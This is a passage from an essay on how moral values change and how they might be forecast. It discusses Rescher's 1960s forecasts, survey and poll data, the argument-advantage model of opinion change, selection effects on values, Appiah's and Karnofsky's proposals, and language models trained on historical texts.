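Rescher analyzed values by what people are prepared to spend on them. Someone who holds a value will put time, money or effort into it because she believes it will benefit somebody. When the required investment or the benefit changes, she may find that she is investing too much or too little. For example, a family that prizes hospitality might put up travelling relatives while inns are scarce, and see less point in it after a cheap hotel opens. On this account, new conditions mostly change how much people invest in a value and do less to change the value itself. Reason complains that neither Rescher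 nor Baier explained how to measure any of this.

In the end Rescher used a questionnaire to compile a list of values likely to change. He expected social accountability to become more important to Americans, and individualism, property rights and personal liberty to become less so. Judging by how he arranged the list, he also expected humanitarianism, rationality and public service to gain importance, and patriotism, the domestic virtues, self-reliance and faith in progress to lose it.

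He seems to have been wrong about individualism. In 2015 the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Michael Varnum found that it had been rising in the United States for about 150 years, on measures such as living alone, giving children unusual names and using individualist words in books. His prediction about public service looks doubtful too. According to the political scientist Robert Putnam, Americans went to club meetings less than half as often in the late 1990s as in the mid-1970s, though people can value public service without going to club meetings.

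Surveys of values themselves cover only the first part of the period. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989) compared four national surveys in which people ranked the same 18 values. Freedom ranked third in both 1968 and 1981, so there was no sign yet of the expected fall in personal liberty. Equality changed most, rising from seventh place in 1968 to fourth in 1971, then dropping to twelfth by 1981. A forecaster who extended the trend of the first three years would have wrongly predicted that equality would keep rising.

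Some of Rescher's predictions, such as the one about the domestic virtues, are too vague to score. Family security ranked first or second throughout those surveys, which suggests that these virtues held up well. But the share of Americans who thought it better for men to work and women to look after the home fell from about two thirds in 1977 to about 40 per cent in 2000. Whether the domestic virtues declined depends on whether Rescher meant concern for the family's security or support for traditional gender roles.

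### Playing at the future

The Pittsburgh group also tried to learn how people in 2000 would judge the world they lived in. *A Use of Simulation for the Study of Future Values* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1966) describes the design of a workshop that simulated social planning to evaluate alternative futures morally. Two teams of planners divided resources among the 20 technologies to speed up the ones they favoured. One team had to maximise national income and the other to enhance human freedom. Other participants then played people living in 2000 and judged the results.

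The two teams made surprisingly similar plans. Reason attributes this largely to the values the planners already shared, since they came from places such as IBM, the RAND Corporation and Harvard. Role-players acting as teenagers, the poor and the old favored the freer world more than those acting as housewives, middle-class employees and the cultural elite did.

This was evidence of what professionals in 1966 imagined a poor person in 2000 would want. They could have been right, but nothing in the game would have shown them if they were wrong. The nurse has the same problem when she pictures someone alone in a dark room, but several of the players shared the same picture and may have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

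### Why experts disagreed

In *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, Rescher (1967) examined a list of values drawn up by a national commission on the year 2000. He noticed that it emphasised social values and ability but left out the traditional virtues of character. The list may have reflected the commission's own values more than those people would hold in 2000.

In *The Future as an Object of Research*, Rescher wrote that the tools for predicting changes in values were "sadly lacking". He considered three methods. Extending past trends works badly when technology changes fast. Mathematical models work well in astronomy, but nobody had one for social change. The third method was to consult experts, who might notice what he called a nascent cause, one that has just begun to operate and is still hidden by more prominent causes. He also listed reasons any expert's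 forecast could fail. A published forecast can provoke people into preventing what it predicts. An assassin can change the course of politics. And we know a good deal about why fashions in ideas and clothes change, but very little about what the next one will be.

Experts looking at the same signs could also reach opposite conclusions. Westinghouse's *Potential Impacts of Cultural Change on the Navy in the 1970's* (1972) collected forecasts for the US Navy. The legal scholar Charles Reich saw a revolution in values that had started with the young and would end by changing the political structure. The futurist Herman Kahn expected a counter-reformation in the 1970s and pointed to the growth of fundamentalist religion as a sign that traditional values would return.

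Reich and Kahn were each partly right. Approval of premarital sex and of working wives kept growing, while conservative Christians became a powerful force in American politics by 1980. Each man had noticed a real movement early and assumed the whole country would follow it. A forecast that different groups would move in different directions would have been more accurate, but neither man's evidence showed how large each group would become.

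### A model built on arguments

Half a century later, researchers at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm built the kind of model that Rescher had missed. It is meant to explain why opinion on moral issues tends to become more liberal, and why it changes faster on some issues than on others. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, state its four assumptions roughly as follows:

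1. People often take part in discussions of moral issues, or overhear them, and so meet arguments for different positions.
2. Both liberals and conservatives accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty. Arguments about purity, loyalty and authority carry weight mainly with conservatives.
3. People on both sides agree about which kinds of argument support which position.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument they accept.

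Suppose one side of a dispute can appeal mostly to fairness and the other mostly to authority. Liberals who hear both will move towards the first side more often than away from it. Conservatives accept both kinds of argument, so in the model they shift on balance only because they sometimes talk to liberals. The first side therefore gains support among liberals and later among conservatives.

To measure a position's advantage, the researchers ask people a question, such as whether the law should forbid prayer in public schools. Each person ticks the arguments that support her own answer, then the ones she would expect an opponent to tick. Her score for "yes" is the share of the four widely accepted kinds of argument that she ticks for "yes", minus the share she ticks for "no". If she ticks harm and fairness for "yes" and liberty for "no", her score is 2/4 − 1/4, or 0.25. The advantage of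 "yes" is the average score of everyone who judged the issue.

A position with a larger advantage should gain support faster. Suppose that a position starts with 20 per cent support, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that its advantage raises the odds by half every decade. Support will be 27 per cent after ten years, 36 after twenty, 46 after thirty and 56 after forty. If a smaller advantage raises the odds by a fifth each decade, support will reach only 34 per cent after forty years. These rates are invented, but the researchers do measure change by the odds.

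The model fitted 44 years of American polls very well. A position's advantage in arguments about harm and fairness predicted whether it was more popular with liberals, whether it was gaining support and how fast. For example, supporters of gay rights had a strong advantage in these arguments, and opinion on gay rights changed especially quickly.

This test is weakened by its timing, because the researchers measured the advantages after most of the changes had happened. By then Americans had heard the winning side's arguments for years, and may have found it easier to think of fairness arguments for gay marriage because that side had won. Eriksson and colleagues report that scores from liberals and from conservatives correlated at 0.92 across 27 issues, so the scores don't just record which side a person is on. But both groups had lived through the same forty years, so knowing which side won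 could have influenced both sets of scores. An earlier study by the group is better evidence because it used the scores to predict changes from one wave of a poll to the next, several years later. Eriksson and colleagues describe those predictions as accurate.

Their own study tested the mechanism in another way. If discussion drives the change, liberals who discuss politics often should have moved further than liberals who seldom do, and the difference should be largest on the issues with the largest advantage. They looked at 81 issues in the General Social Survey (4,395 respondents) and 27 in the American National Election Studies (17,653 respondents). Liberals who discussed politics more often were more likely to hold the liberal position, especially on issues with a large advantage. Among conservatives, the amount of discussion made little difference.

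The model predicts this, but people who talk a lot about politics also tend to know their party's positions. Liberals who learn those positions from politicians and then talk about them would produce much the same pattern, although it is less clear why they would do so most on issues with a large advantage.

### The polls since 2019

Recent polls are a harder test of the model because they were taken after the period it was built to explain. Gallup found that Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from 63 per cent in 2019 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 68 per cent by 2025. The share who considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also rose from 63 per cent in 2019 to 71 per cent in 2022, but it was 64 per cent in 2023 and again in 2025. Support for the death penalty fell from 56 per cent in 2019 to 52 per cent in 2025, continuing a long decline.

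All three moved in the liberal direction over the full six years, which does not refute the model. But the model predicts fast growth on gay relations, and the total gain there was only one point.

The figures by party fit the model less well. Among Republicans, support for same-sex marriage reached 55 per cent in 2021 and had fallen to 41 per cent by 2025, while support among Democrats stayed close to 90 per cent. The model can explain why support among conservatives might stop rising, since this would happen if they stopped talking to liberals. It can't easily explain why it would fall, because it assumes that conservatives' discussions with one another have no net effect. Some other influence must have lowered their support, and party leaders are an obvious candidate, as they are for the lasting changes that Kiley and Vaisey found on gay rights. The fall may prove temporary, as equality's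 rise in the Rokeach rankings did, and a few years of polls aren't enough to confirm or refute a theory about change over decades.

### What the model holds fixed

The model gives each position a single score for all years. This assumes that the same kinds of argument will keep persuading the same kinds of people, and that each position will stay connected to the same arguments. These relationships are the model's version of deep parameters. If they weren't stable, scores collected now couldn't explain opinion in 1975 or predict it in 2050.

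The third assumption seems reasonable over forty years in one country, but either part of it could fail under a radical change. After a terrible epidemic, a society might give purity arguments much more weight. People also can't score a position on harm unless they can tell whom it harms. If someone deletes one of ten copies of a neighbour's mind, some people will say that a person has been killed and others that only a file has been deleted. They won't agree on which side the harm argument supports, so the assumption fails and the model gives no forecast.

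The model does show how present values can predict later opinions that few people now hold. In 1975 most Americans disapproved of gay relationships, but many of them also thought it wrong to harm others or treat them unfairly. The standards by which they could be persuaded were a good guide to opinion in 2015, even though their disapproval was a poor one. This doesn't show that careful reflection would have led them to the later opinion. An argument can gain support because it is familiar and easy to accept, and the model works the same way whether or not the argument is sound.

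### Maps of what might happen

To map possible future values, Danaher describes a value system by what people consider good or bad, whose interests they count, how they rank these things and what attitude they take to them, such as promoting or protecting them. A system can change when people add or drop a good, widen or narrow the circle of those whose interests count, or revise the ranking. The abolition of slavery could be described as widening the circle or as ranking people already in it higher.

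Danaher's own map starts from Morris's theory but replaces energy with intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems. A society can rely mainly on individuals, groups or machines for this, and Danaher thinks it will develop values that protect whichever it relies on. For instance, one that depends on individuals will prize self-reliance and reward clever people. He draws the three as the corners of a triangle and places real societies somewhere inside it. In his view, the main tension for most of history was between the individual and the group, and machines have only recently become a third option.

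The triangle is useful for noticing possibilities, but it would be hard to prove wrong because a society that moved in any direction would still be somewhere inside it. Danaher calls it informed speculation, and worries that a single author will concentrate on one technology and his own favourite values. He recommends that groups from several disciplines first produce ideas separately and then criticise them together. This might have helped the planners in Pittsburgh, but only if they had invited people who disagreed with them.

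Hopster, who would include only realistic possibilities on the map, also wants it to draw more on history. In early twentieth-century England, people treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter, and hardly anyone there does now. Since morality often changes in response to problems, he suggests asking which problems a society is about to face. He also wants to know which present signs predict a change. It is unclear, for example, whether widespread disagreement about a practice means that opinion is about to change, or whether a value that has lasted for centuries without serious challenge is safe from change.

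Hopster borrows an approach to planning from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it highly unlikely that the Atlantic gulf stream would be overturned this century. Hopster argues that planners should still prepare for it because it could happen and would do great harm. An engineer could likewise start with the changes in values that would make her design harmful, then ask which of them are realistic. Suppose she designs a camera system for a city whose residents don't mind being watched. She needs only a good reason to think they could start to mind, even if she doesn't know how likely that is, and a way to switch the cameras off.

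### Values that spread because their holders do

Jim Buhler, who has written a series of posts about which values will control the distant future, argues that later values could differ from ours in a direction we can partly foresee, because some values help the people who hold them become more numerous or powerful. He offers this as an alternative to the common assumption that later values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict.

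Values can become more influential without anyone changing their mind, as with the farming villages that outgrew their neighbours. People who care about the distant future may save more, and so leave more to heirs or institutions that share their outlook. People whose religion encourages large families may have more children. Communities that want to settle new territory will end up with more of it than those that prefer to stay at home.

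Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a population belongs to a strict religious community whose couples have six children on average, and that 85 per cent of the children stay. Each generation of the community is then 2.55 times the size of the last. If couples outside have 1.6 children, each generation there is 0.8 times the size of the last. After six generations, or something like 150 to 180 years, the community makes up about half the population. (This ignores the people who leave, who would add slightly to the numbers outside.)

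The result depends heavily on how many children stay in the community. If only half stay, the community makes up about 4 per cent of the population after six generations. The Amish, a traditional Christian group in North America, have large families and few people leave, and they have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000. But their neighbours trade with them and tolerate them on terms that might not last if the Amish became the majority. A radical change could also alter how many children they have and how many people leave.

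Buhler applies the same reasoning to civilisations that spread through space. Those that most want to fill the universe with things they value have a strong reason to expand, while those that care mainly about preventing suffering may hold back for fear of creating more of it. If so, concern about suffering could become rarer as the expanders take over. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, had already given a reason to doubt this in 2012. He argued that almost any long-term aim is easier to achieve with more resources, so patient people with very different values could all decide to expand first and pursue their aims afterwards. Selection would then favour patience but have little effect on how common the other values are.

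In forecasts of this kind, what most people now want matters little. Forecasters look at how people's values differ, including those of very small minorities, and ask which values will become more common. They may learn more about later values from 0.1 per cent of people than from a survey of everyone else.

We can't learn which values people would hold after reflection from a forecast based on selection, because selection doesn't depend on whether a value could withstand examination. Suppose a nurse with no children or pupils thought carefully for thirty years and concluded that contact with the physical world mattered more than comfort. Her conclusion might be lost when she died, while her neighbour's ten grandchildren might love simulated life without ever having thought about it. The forecast could correctly predict what people will value in 2300 without giving anyone alive today a reason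 to value it.

### Picking out durable values now

Some writers have tried to identify which present practices or principles will look wrong in hindsight. In a 2010 article for the *Washington Post*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that future generations may condemn a practice. The first is that people have already heard the case against it. The second is that its defenders usually appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering a moral argument. The third is that those who benefit from it avoid learning the details. All three applied to slavery. Its defenders asked how anyone could grow cotton without it, and people who wore the cotton didn't think about where it came from. Appiah thought that future generations might condemn today's prisons, factory farms, isolation of the elderly and treatment of the environment.

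It is too early to tell how accurate his list is. The number of people in American prisons has fallen since 2010, but Americans eat more meat per person than they did then.

Appiah's three signs that a practice will come to be condemned don't always work when applied to older cases. In 1900, drinking alcohol in America showed all three. Campaigners had argued for decades that it led to beaten wives and hungry children. Drinkers mostly answered that people had always drunk and always would, and few of them went to look at the families. The country banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, and most Americans now see nothing wrong with a glass of wine. Appiah chose his signs by looking at practices that people did come to condemn. To know how far to trust the signs, we would also need to count the practices that showed them and survived.

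Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, looks for principles rather than practices. In a 2022 essay he asks what a "future-proof" ethics would be like, meaning one that would still look good after much more moral learning and progress. He considers an approach that applies a few principles systematically, gives everyone's welfare equal weight and counts every being that can feel. Part of its appeal is that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued in the eighteenth century for kinder treatment of animals and wrote a defence of homosexuality that he didn't dare to publish.

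Bentham is an impressive example, but he also spent years promoting the Panopticon, a prison where a hidden guard could watch any inmate at any time, which many people now find sinister. A fair test would compare the proposals of all the reformers, including forgotten ones, who reasoned from a few principles with the proposals of people who trusted common sense.

Karnofsky has doubts of his own, and wrote dialogues in which he argues with himself. In one, he considers whether preventing enough headaches could be worth more than saving a life. Under the systematic approach, it could. If a principle leads to a verdict that almost everyone rejects, people have to give up either the principle or the verdict, and we can't tell which later generations will keep.

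Appiah and Karnofsky are also predicting different things. Appiah asks what later people will condemn, which their opinions will eventually show. Karnofsky asks what would look good after progress, so if people in 2200 were crueller than we are, their contempt for his principles wouldn't be evidence against those principles. Because his proposal is closer to a forecast of the values people would hold on reflection, no future poll can confirm it.

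### Language models trained on old texts

Researchers cannot interview people from past centuries, so some have begun to question language models trained on what those people wrote. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues further trained existing models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They asked these models moral questions and used the answers as a record of how values had changed. They then gave other AI systems several tasks, including predicting the next century's answers from those of earlier centuries.

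Most of this work describes past values rather than forecasting future ones, and the historical record is incomplete. Thirteenth-century writers were mostly clergy, while almost anyone can write in the twenty-first century. If the later model's output is less religious, this may be because ordinary people became less devout or because they learned to write. The task of anticipating the next century does test prediction, but it covers only eight century-to-century steps, all from a single course of history. The models were also trained on a great deal of modern text before their historical training, so the output of a fifteenth-century model might reflect information about later events.

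A model that had never seen later texts would avoid this last problem. Late in 2025 the economist Hans-Joachim Voth and his colleagues described models trained from scratch on writing from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. If a researcher asks such a model whether women should vote, the answer reflects what people wrote at the time. To test prediction, she would have to ask the model how opinion will change and then compare its estimates with what happened. She would also need to choose the questions without favouring changes that later became famous, and to include many opinions that hardly moved. Otherwise a model could score well by predicting that everything would become more liberal.

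A good score would show that writing up to 1913 contained information about later values. It would be weaker evidence about radical change, since by 1913 the richest countries already had factories, cities, newspapers and campaigns for women's votes. Using a model trained only on writing up to 1700 would be a harder test, but far less writing survives from that period, and peasants wrote very little of it.
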